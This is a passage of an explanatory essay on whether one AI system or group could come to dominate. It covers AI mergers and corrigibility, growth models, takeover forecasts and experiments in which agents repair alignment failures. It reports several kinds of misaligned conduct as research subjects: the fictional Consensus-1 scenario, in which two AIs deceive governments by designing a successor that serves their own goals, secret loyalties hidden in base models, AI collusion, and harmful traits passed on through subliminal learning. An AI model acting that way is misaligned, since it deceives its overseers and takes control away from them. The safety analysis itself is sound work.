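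A defender of the argument can reply that the AIs don't need a formula. They might isolate the parts of their networks that rank outcomes, or negotiate a compromise in ordinary language and train a successor to follow it. But they would then have the same problem human developers have now, which is how to make a neural network adopt the intended goals and confirm that it has. The argument therefore applies mainly to AIs that understand neural networks much better than people do.

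AI systems need much less to cooperate than to merge. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents organised themselves into teams without being instructed to. However, Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Agents that share an objective have no conflicting goals for a merger to combine.

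### What mergers would mean for law and human control

In a later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considers what easy mergers between AIs would mean for people. Hanson had compared humanity's future among far more capable machines to retirement in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought people could be fairly safe if the machines used the same law among themselves as they used with people. Dai replies that AIs that can merge don't need law to keep the peace among themselves, so they would lose nothing if the laws that protect people disappeared.

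Dai also sees a conflict with corrigibility, an AI's property of letting people shut it down or change how it works. A corrigible AI could not merge with one that refuses such control, because the successor cannot both accept and refuse it. If mergers bring a large advantage, developers who keep their AIs corrigible would put those AIs at a disadvantage. Two corrigible AIs could still merge if their owners agreed on who would control the successor, but the owners would have to negotiate that themselves, which removes much of the saving that made mergers attractive.

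### Consensus-1, a fictional merger

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in 2025, describes a merger of two superintelligent AIs in one of its two endings. The United States and China each rely on one of the AIs, and the two AIs help negotiate a peace treaty. The governments agree to replace both with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose official purpose is to enforce the treaty. Each country inspects the other's progress as they install new hardware that can run only Consensus-1. But the human experts depend on advice from the two AIs, which design Consensus-1 to serve a compromise between their own goals. The governments believe it is a neutral enforcer, and humanity loses control.

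The scenario shows how AIs might be able to verify a handover when the people who approve it cannot. It is not evidence that this will happen, because its events are invented and depend on the assumption that the two AIs could combine their goals, which is the point in dispute.

An AI that starts out enforcing a treaty honestly would have to keep doing so. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* examines whether an institution could keep acting on a fixed set of values. Institutions today delegate work to people, whose goals often differ from those of the people they work for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove this problem by doing all the work that an institution needs to survive. However, Forethought also notes that humanity currently knows less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling people. Using AI to enforce a treaty would therefore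 replace a familiar risk with one that is less well understood. If the enforcer did stay faithful to the treaty, any mistakes in the text could last as long as the enforcer did.

### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people can escape constant conflict by submitting to a sovereign, which he called Leviathan. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) proposes an "AI Leviathan", a collective of AIs and humans that restrains harmful AIs. Its members would remain separate rather than merge.

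The proposal responds to a worry Hendrycks shares with Millidge, that competition will lead less scrupulous AIs to displace those that care about people. Hendrycks expects companies to copy whichever AIs work best, and an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it. Making individual systems safe is therefore not enough, and harmful behaviour also has to be unprofitable. For example, if cheating earns an AI 10 units, and a collective catches half of all cheats and takes 30 units from each one it catches, cheating loses 5 units on average.

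Hibbard (2015) reaches a similar conclusion in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, warning that competing AI systems may be dangerous to humans and that safety constraints on them may be hard to enforce. He proposes a design that he calls collectivist and intrusive, although his own political instincts are somewhat libertarian.

Hendrycks names power concentration, collusion and systemic failure as risks of an AI Leviathan. An authority that can restrain every AI can probably restrain people as well, and it would know a great deal about them. Hibbard imagines a company that gives everyone an electronic companion and connects them all to one central AI. The central AI learns who influences whom from people's conversations with their companions, and it can use this knowledge to promote policies that benefit the company. An authority that monitored everyone's AIs could gather similar information.

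Collusion would be hard to detect if the human members relied on the AI members for evidence. If all enforcement ran through one system, a single fault could leave every harmful AI unrestrained. A collective of many different AIs would reduce both dangers, provided most of them did not come from one base model.

### Baronchelli's case for dividing powers

Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how groups form conventions, doubts that a single sovereign is the likely outcome. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them.

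The way companies sell personal agents somewhat supports this. *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (von Thun, 2026) argues that an agent that knows a user's preferences and works through their email, calendar and bank is much harder to leave than a chatbot. Google bundles its agent with Search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office. Each company starts with its own large user base, which favours several platforms over one. But von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, thinks the market could tip towards either monopoly or oligopoly.

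Baronchelli is most concerned about prices and standard terms that nobody authorised. A person who authorises an agent to buy something is responsible for that purchase, but thousands of agents dealing with one another settle on terms that no person chose. He cites simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms learned to charge above competitive prices without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents based on language models. Strict control within each platform would not solve this problem, because if the agents belong to different platforms, no platform can correct the price alone, and each may profit from it.

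People represented by weaker AI models may not notice that they are getting worse deals. Baronchelli describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which its Claude models bought and sold items for 69 employees. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. Those with the stronger model got better prices. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people with the weaker model rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly as the others did, so an authority that only responded to complaints would have missed the difference.

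Baronchelli wants different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in markets, where a stock exchange sets trading rules, a regulator investigates abuse and a court awards damages. His test is whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm.

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows what dividing powers could involve. Amazon claims the right to exclude Perplexity's agent from its site, even when a customer has authorised the agent to act. The JOLT Digest, published by the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, suggests that the customer's authorisation should determine whom an agent acts for, while the platform's permission determines where it may act. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes giving users more power through agents they control. It calls for public access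 to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, for open standards, and for rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

Several institutions with divided powers take longer to act than one, and the delay matters more if an AI is attacking computer systems than if agents are overcharging for bicycles. The institutions also have to use different AI systems, or an error in one shared model could mislead the platform, the regulator and the court.

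## Models and forecasts of a growing lead

An AI system could also become dominant by improving faster than its rivals for long enough, without any attack or agreement. Growth models show when a small lead would widen or close.

### When a small lead grows

Suppose that a number *x* measures how capable an AI system is, and that the system's speed of improvement depends only on the level it has reached:

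dx/dt = x^φ

The left side is the speed of improvement at time *t*, and the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly that speed depends on *x*. If φ is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. As the system improves, the percentage growth rate falls if φ is below 1 and rises if φ is above 1.

Two systems start at 1.1 and 1.0, so the leader is 10% ahead. The table shows how they compare later.

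| φ | Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 24,229 | 22,026 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

This is only an illustration, with arbitrary units and starting values. With φ = 2, the leader's capability would become infinite shortly after *t* = 0.9. No real system can do that, so the equation has to fail before then.

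In all three cases, the follower reaches each level a constant 0.09 to 0.10 time units after the leader, but how much the leader can do in that time changes. With φ = 0.5, the delay soon makes little difference, while with φ = 2 it eventually gives the leader enough time to multiply its capability. The mistake in Kokotajlo's original argument was to confuse a lead in time with a lead in ideas.

In AI development, φ combines two opposing effects. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work, which lowers φ. But better AI can do more of the research, which raises φ. The value also depends on how *x* is measured. If a developer used the logarithm of *x* as its capability score, the system with φ = 1 would appear to improve at a constant rate.

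### Adding copying

So far, the follower has learned nothing from the leader. Now let φ be 1 and let the follower also gain *k* times the gap in each unit of time. If *L* is the leader's capability and *F* the follower's,

dL/dt = L

dF/dt = F + k(L − F)

The gap as a share of the leader's capability then shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt). It starts at 9.1% (0.1/1.1). After 10 time units it is 3.3% if *k* is 0.1, and less than 0.1% if *k* is 0.5.

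Here *k* stands for everything that lets a follower benefit from the leader's work, such as published papers, staff who change employers, distillation and stolen model files. Secrecy and restrictions on access lower *k*. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how large *k* is.

Copying at a fixed rate may not be enough to close the gap if φ is above 1. With φ = 2, the relative gap shrinks only while the follower's capability is below *k*. If *k* is 2, the gap falls from 9% to about 7% as the follower climbs from 1 to 2, and then it widens. By *t* = 0.9 the leader is 2.3 times as capable as the follower, which is still a large lead, though far smaller than the 11 times it would be without copying. Someone who measured the gap only early on would conclude that the follower was catching up.

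For small leads, the same equations give a general rule. The relative gap grows at a rate of roughly

(φ − 1) × g − k

where *g* is the current growth rate of capability. If φ is 1 or less, any copying closes the gap. If φ is above 1, the gap may still close. Suppose φ is 1.2, capability grows at a rate of 100% a year and *k* is 0.3. The result is 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1, so the gap shrinks by about 10% a year even though the whole field is accelerating. It begins to widen once growth passes 150% a year.

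### RAND's model of two blocs

A lead in capability may also bring money and experience, which the simple equation leaves out. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, includes both in a model of two economic blocs competing in artificial general intelligence. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps reinforcing itself until nothing the follower can feasibly do would restore the balance in time to matter. The definition concerns resources, and does not imply that the leader wants to dominate anyone or that its economic advantage brings military power.

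The model tracks the gaps between the blocs: *q* for the quality of their AI, *u* for how widely they use it, *h* for the hardware available to run it and *y* for income. Each gap is a logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the blocs are equal. The leader starts with a temporary advantage. Once that has faded, the gaps change as follows:

dq/dt = λ₁q + β × min(u, h)

du/dt = ρq + λ₂u − τ × max(u − h, 0)

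dh/dt = μy + λ₃h

In the first equation, the quality gap changes with its own size and with how much AI each bloc actually runs, because use produces data and experience (β). Hardware limits this effect, so the equation uses the smaller of *u* and *h*. In the second, better AI leads to wider use (ρ), but hardware holds back a bloc that wants to use more AI than it can run (τ). In the third, richer blocs reinvest by buying more hardware (μ). In another version of the model, other capital, such as factories, adjusts slowly to differences in productivity.

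Each λ term is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink if the other gaps had no effect on it. With a λ₁ of −0.14, the follower would halve the quality gap in about five years. A positive λ₁ means that better AI widens the quality gap by itself, which Sytsma associates with an intelligence explosion. In the simpler model, (φ − 1) × g − k plays the same role as λ₁.

There are three main routes to lasting dominance. The first is a positive λ₁. The second is a flywheel between use and quality, which needs no intelligence explosion. If hardware is plentiful and both gaps would otherwise close, the lead still grows when

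βρ > λ₁λ₂

The third route runs through reinvestment when hardware is scarce. With capital that adjusts quickly, the condition is

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

Sytsma gives example values for several possible futures. In his flywheel case, β and ρ are both 0.9 and all three λ terms are −0.2. This makes the left side of the second route's condition 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the lead grows even though each gap would close quickly by itself. In a case where AI progress stalls, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the blocs return to parity.

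In a third example, scarce hardware prevents a runaway lead. With β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and the λ terms at −0.15, the lead would grow if hardware were unlimited, because βρ (0.08) is greater than the product of the λ terms (0.0225). But if hardware is the limit and μ is 0.05, the reinvestment condition fails, because 0.010 is less than 0.015. The leader still stays ahead for the 20 years of the simulation. Scarce hardware could instead make the lead grow if the leader put more of its income into chips and data centres, since the follower could not afford to match it.

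### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start was 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs moved back towards parity. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires its annual growth rate to be about 26 percentage points higher. A longer head start made such extreme gaps more common but had little effect on how often the blocs diverged.

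These shares depend on the parameter ranges, so they are not probabilities. The range for λ₁ matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of it is positive, so the assumption that better AI widens the quality gap by itself was built into about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold income gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁. About 78% of the runs with a positive λ₁ reached that gap, compared with about 5% of the others. If the range had been centred on zero, far fewer runs would have ended in extreme dominance.

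The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, and assumes that automated research would quadruple that rate. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for overall quality and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after rivals have copied what they can. Multiplying these gives about 0.5. If only a tenth of the speed-up remained, the limit would be about 0.2.

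What the follower can do about the divergence also depends on its cause. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slow the leader's AI progress and hardware expansion, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 6% of the cases with a positive λ₁ and 68% of the others. The second figure comes from only about 80 runs, but the difference is large. Acting before the income gap reached fivefold helped more in the cases with a positive λ₁, although even a strong package then prevented only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps.

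Several of the model's simplifications probably make dominance look easier to achieve than it would be. The model keeps the blocs' catch-up rates constant, whereas a real follower might try harder as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that this extra effort would make divergence less common and turn unlimited gaps into very large but finite ones. He also leaves out alliances and political responses. Finally, he assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, though he finds that relaxing this assumption does not necessarily prevent dominance.

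Each bloc in the model could contain many competing AI developers. The United States could, for example, have a decisive economic advantage over China while five American companies each held a fifth of the market. The equations could describe two companies instead, but the catch-up rates would have to reflect how easily companies copy each other and how readily customers switch.

### Evidence on feedback in AI research

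Most of RAND's extreme outcomes depend on a strong feedback loop in which advances in AI speed up further AI research. AI systems already do part of this research, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes for the company's own models, but partial automation is not enough to make progress accelerate on its own.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the feedback would have to be to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power for training. Its central quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in the speed of algorithmic progress caused by a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level.

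This total elasticity is φ, with *x* as algorithmic efficiency. Below 1, percentage growth slows down; at 1, it stays constant; above 1, it accelerates. In their baseline model the elasticity is the sum of two loops:

direct effect of past progress + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research)

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8, so progress slows unless researchers add more people or computing power. If AI became twice as useful for research, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate. These numbers are invented, but they show how the loop could cross the threshold without any change in the kind of work AI does.

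For their estimate, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would be self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would rise to about 2.4 times its starting level at 9% per point, and to about 4 times at 15%. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback has been getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

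If φ is still below 1, RAND's runs with a negative λ₁ are more relevant for now, and few of those ended in extreme dominance. But the 9% figure is a weak basis for confidence, because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and speeding up an engineer does not necessarily speed up a whole research project by the same amount. Other inputs are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency across the whole training process grows 3.5-fold a year and another that it grows tenfold. If research effort tripled each year, the return to research would be about 1.1 on the first estimate and 2.1 on the second. They found no public data on how much computing power developers use to run AI for research.

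A self-sustaining acceleration could also stop, because experiments need computing power and AI might be unable to replace human judgement about which experiments are worth running. Suppose training has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while one step improves and slows down when the other becomes the bottleneck.

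The kind of improvement that agents find matters for the same reason. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. It starts from several researchers' observation that agents have so far found only easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If so, a developer that begins using such agents might progress quickly until the easy improvements run out. A rival with similar agents could then find the same improvements and catch up.

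*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If an improvement worth 10 units leads to another worth 8 in the next development cycle, then 6.4, and so on, the number is 0.8 and the improvements total 50 units. If the number is 1.1, each improvement is larger than the last and the feedback sustains itself. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because developers are buying more chips.

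Crossing the threshold does not necessarily mean that the leader pulls away. Cunningham and colleagues study the speed of progress, not who benefits from it. If every leading developer has similar agents and methods spread quickly, all of them may accelerate together. One developer pulls away only if its own feedback widens its lead faster than copying narrows it, which is the condition (φ − 1) × g > k.

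Money could widen a lead even without a self-sustaining acceleration in research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI increases a company's revenue, and the company spends that revenue on chips and data that improve its AI further. This loop closely resembles RAND's reinvestment route, and they say it is already happening in individual companies. Rivals have revenue and investors too, so the leader pulls further ahead only if its advantage in AI brings a large enough advantage in spending.

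### Forecasts and their conditions

Some forecasters estimate the probability of an outcome directly, without equations. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives before 2100 and that researchers solve alignment. Solving alignment here means that AI systems dependably carry out the wishes of whoever controls them. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions will hold would multiply the two figures to get about 12%, then add the chance that the outcome happens without both conditions holding to get an overall estimate.

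Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two most likely are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI and that a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes through the head of an AI company account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because the company's own government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The figures combine intuitive estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges for them.

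Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is mainly worried about AI that people cannot control. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He expects capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI automates AI research. His prediction is more definite than the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues but compatible with it, since they also think that the feedback may soon become strong enough.

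*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) relays the host's report that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development.

The 23% and the coin flip are estimates of different things, so they cannot be added together or treated as rivals. One assumes that people can control AI, while the other is largely about whether they can. Neither estimates how likely a single system is to dominate the others. The authors also chose their own questions, and there is no record of similar past events to check their answers against.

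### Control by a few people and dominance by one system

Suppose a president commands a hundred AI systems, built by ten companies, that run the army, the police and the tax office. Every system obeys the president, and another could replace any of them within a day, so the president has enormous power even though no system is dominant.

Suppose all AI systems rely on one service to repair their faults, and nobody can replace it. A public body runs the service, and an elected parliament oversees it. The service dominates its ecosystem, although no small group controls it.

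Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, asks separately how many superintelligent systems there are and whether they follow their operators or an impersonal set of values. Kokotajlo's hopes also depend on this distinction. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he gives roughly 25–30% odds to a good outcome in which countries coordinate and democratic processes decide what a handful of superintelligent systems should value. Those few systems would control almost everything, but many people would have had a say in their goals.

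A small group could rule through many AI systems because these can replace the people whose cooperation rulers now need. Dean Ball points out in *These Parchment Barriers* that governments have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. A state with autonomous weapons, automated offices and income from data centres might no longer need their consent. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar similarly asks what would happen to checks and balances if an elite could get around them with vast AI workforces.

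Having many systems offers little protection here if they all have the same loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, and that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. If a developer hid such a loyalty in a base model, every system adapted from that model might inherit the loyalty, even if they had different owners and did different work.

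People could also lose control without a ruling group or a dominant AI system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture, with no coordinated attempt to seize power. Companies and states that kept people in charge would lose out to those that did not. The AI systems involved could be numerous, varied and evenly matched.

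The remedies differ as well. Rules that let the president's hundred systems refuse illegal orders might reduce the president's power, but getting the systems from twenty companies instead of ten would not. The other systems would still depend on the repair service if it had better oversight, so they would need a second service that could find and fix the same faults.

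## Experiments in which AI systems repair and upgrade others

The growth models depend on how well AI systems can improve AI systems. Several research groups have begun to test this directly by having an AI system change another system or a copy of itself, then measuring whether the result is better. Nearly all of these experiments use a loop in which the editing system proposes a change, a test scores the changed version, and a rule determines whether to keep it.

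An AI system that repairs or upgrades another may change the instructions and code around the other system's model, the data and methods used to train it, or its parameters directly. No experiment described here followed a group of competing systems over time, so none measured whether an ecosystem becomes more concentrated. The experiments do give some indication of which systems can repair others and what a repaired system still needs afterwards.

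### Prompts and surrounding code

Rewriting the harness around a model avoids the expense of retraining it. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a coding agent that modifies its own code but not its underlying model. Each new version attempts a set of programming problems, and those that do well enough go into an archive from which later versions branch off. The share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, reportedly rose from 20% to 50%. A later system, AIDE², rewrites the tools and instructions of an agent that runs experiments, and keeps a rewrite only if the agent then scores better on separate tasks.

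Without such a test, the results can be much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to improve a research agent's harness after disappointing pilot runs. Fable 5 had the logs of those runs but no benchmark score. It gave too much weight to a single example and changed rules throughout the harness, and none of the changes seemed to fix the main problems. Anthropic had deliberately limited this model's abilities in AI research, which may have contributed.

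An improved harness is a set of files, so it keeps working without the system that wrote it. If a developer publishes it, every user of the same model can benefit. Those users still depend on the model's provider, as they did before.

### Repairing alignment failures

A repair that changes the model itself can last longer. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to fix ten alignment failures in small open-weight models with about two to seven billion parameters. Alignment failures are ways a model departs from what its developers intend, and the ten included sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

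Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far, chose a method and described it in a short paper. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The other agents could see the result and reuse the code.

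A repair's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, raising a model from 40% to 91% closes 85% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven repairs. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%, and it drops to zero if either benchmark doesn't improve. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

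The agents found repairs for all ten failures. The best-scoring methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also generally worked when tested with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system puts another through difficult conversations.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

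Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers proposed only about four ideas for each failure and could not test and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If human ideas and agent methods were equally good and equally variable, the best one would still come from the agents about 97% of the time. Making more attempts is still a practical advantage, because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

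### Who can do the repairing

The main experiment used a strong model to repair weak ones. The monitor barred the agents from training on outputs from Opus 4.8 or any larger model. Most methods used the weak model's own outputs instead, so the improvement came from the choice of method rather than from copying a better model's behaviour. Anyone who has the method can apply it again without Opus 4.8, so this kind of repair need not make everyone depend on the strongest model.

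Chen and colleagues also tried a weaker repairer, Claude Sonnet 5. It wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training and was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on Petri, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

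This is some of the most direct evidence that a repairer need not be the strongest system in its ecosystem. The result is narrow because Petri both guided the search and supplied the final comparison, and because it covered only the ten failures. Both models also came from Anthropic, which has access to their parameters. Even a highly capable outside repairer could not retrain a closed model without the developer's cooperation.

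In a related experiment, described in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026), agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers. An earlier repair agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). Its code is public, which lowers the risk of depending on a single provider, although someone still has to supply the model that runs it.

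The repairs made by Chen's agents last without further work from the agents, but a model may develop a new fault after its next round of training. The agents need a benchmark for that fault before they can repair it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training, so old faults might also return.

The repairs also tended to be similar. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. If many developers used the same repair agent, their models might end up with similar weaknesses even if they started from different base models.

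Benchmarks can also miss important faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, mainly in work that is hard to check. The August experiment avoided such work by using established benchmarks. An automated repairer could therefore do very well on known faults and still give developers false confidence about unknown ones.

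### Learning which training recipes work

Chen's agents could test every idea because each test took only half an hour. Testing ideas for training a language model from scratch costs far more. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a reinforcement learning (training by reward) programme that needs results for 25,600 proposals. At 45 chip-hours each, the tests would take about 1.15 million chip-hours and cost more than $16 million.

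The researchers replaced most of the tests with predictions. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, to propose changes to how a small language model is built or trained. A second language model reads the records of 100 real experiments and predicts the benefit of each proposed change. Reinforcement learning then makes the first model more likely to produce proposals with a high predicted benefit. From time to time, the system tests the proposals with the highest predicted benefit and adds the results to the records.

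The real tests expose ideas that the predictor overrates. Without these tests, training would push the first model towards those ideas. When Lin and colleagues left the records unchanged, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance.

They then compared the trained model with its original version and with GPT-6-sol, a frontier model, on tasks none of them had seen. The table gives results for models that produce text one token at a time. Gains, in thousandths of a bit per byte, measure how much better the small model predicts text.

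| Source of proposals | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse | How often the trained model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | −7.9 | 70% | 93% |
| Original Qwen model with 300 records | 4.0 | 41% | 67% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 records | 6.2 | 30% | 52% |
| Trained Qwen model | 17.1 | 39% | – |

On average, the trained model's proposals gained almost three times as much as GPT-6-sol's. But when GPT-6-sol had the records, the trained model won only 52% of direct comparisons (31 of 60), so its higher average comes more from the size of the differences than from how often it won. It was also more likely than GPT-6-sol with records to make things worse. Its lead was clearer on diffusion models, which produce text by refining many tokens together. There it won 72% of comparisons against GPT-6-sol with records.

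This is partly reassuring about dominance, because a mid-sized open-weight model with specialised training could match or beat a frontier model at choosing experiments, and its owner keeps that ability. But much of the improvement came from the records, since showing them to the original model was enough to turn an average loss into a gain. A large developer runs far more experiments than anyone else and can keep the results private, so this method might also help it extend its lead.

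The experiment doesn't show how well these recipes would work on commercial models, which are much larger. Kirgis and colleagues note that in one reported case from industry, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to train a smaller model, Luna, and saving its researchers several weeks, although the technical document accompanying the release doesn't mention this contribution.

### Distillation

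Most of the repairs by Chen's agents worked without a stronger teacher, whereas distillation deliberately uses one. The student model may train only on the teacher's answers, or it may also learn the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 90% of the time and Sydney 8% of the time, the student learns both numbers. These probabilities carry more information than a single answer, but companies that sell access to a model often provide only its text.

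The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes off-policy from on-policy distillation. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from existing material, such as a file of the teacher's answers, while in on-policy distillation the student writes its own answers and the teacher responds to them during training. If the teacher's owner withdraws access, a developer who already has a file of answers can finish off-policy training, but on-policy training would stop.

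Distillation improves weaker systems, which makes it a common subject of commercial disputes. But if many developers distil from the same teacher model, its mistakes can reach all of their products, and counting the developers would not reveal this risk.

### Subliminal learning

Filtering a teacher model's outputs may not keep an unwanted trait out of a student model trained on them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a teacher by instructing a base model to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and they filtered out anything that wasn't a number in the expected format. They trained a second copy of the base model on the filtered lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this student chose the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

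More serious traits passed on in the same way. One teacher had learned to write insecure computer code and, as a side effect, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Its student trained only on numbers, after a filter removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, while students of normal teachers almost never did.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified calculation explains why a shared base matters. Suppose that the student has the base model's parameters, and that the teacher's parameters differ from them by a small amount *t*. Let *J* describe how the model's outputs on the training text change when its parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jt*. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared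 difference, its parameters move by

s = ηJᵀJt

where η is the size of the step. To find out whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the two movements together:

t · s = η|Jt|²

The right side can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs on the training text differ at all, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait. If the student and teacher have different base models, the same parameter plays a different role in each network, and the argument no longer applies.

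In these deliberately simple experiments, one teacher with one strong trait supplied all of the training text. Commercial training sets mix many sources, which could weaken the effect. Still, a repair agent that writes training data for another model from the same base model could pass on a fault that no reader would find in the data. Using a repair agent from a different base model would remove most of this risk.

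### Editing parameters directly

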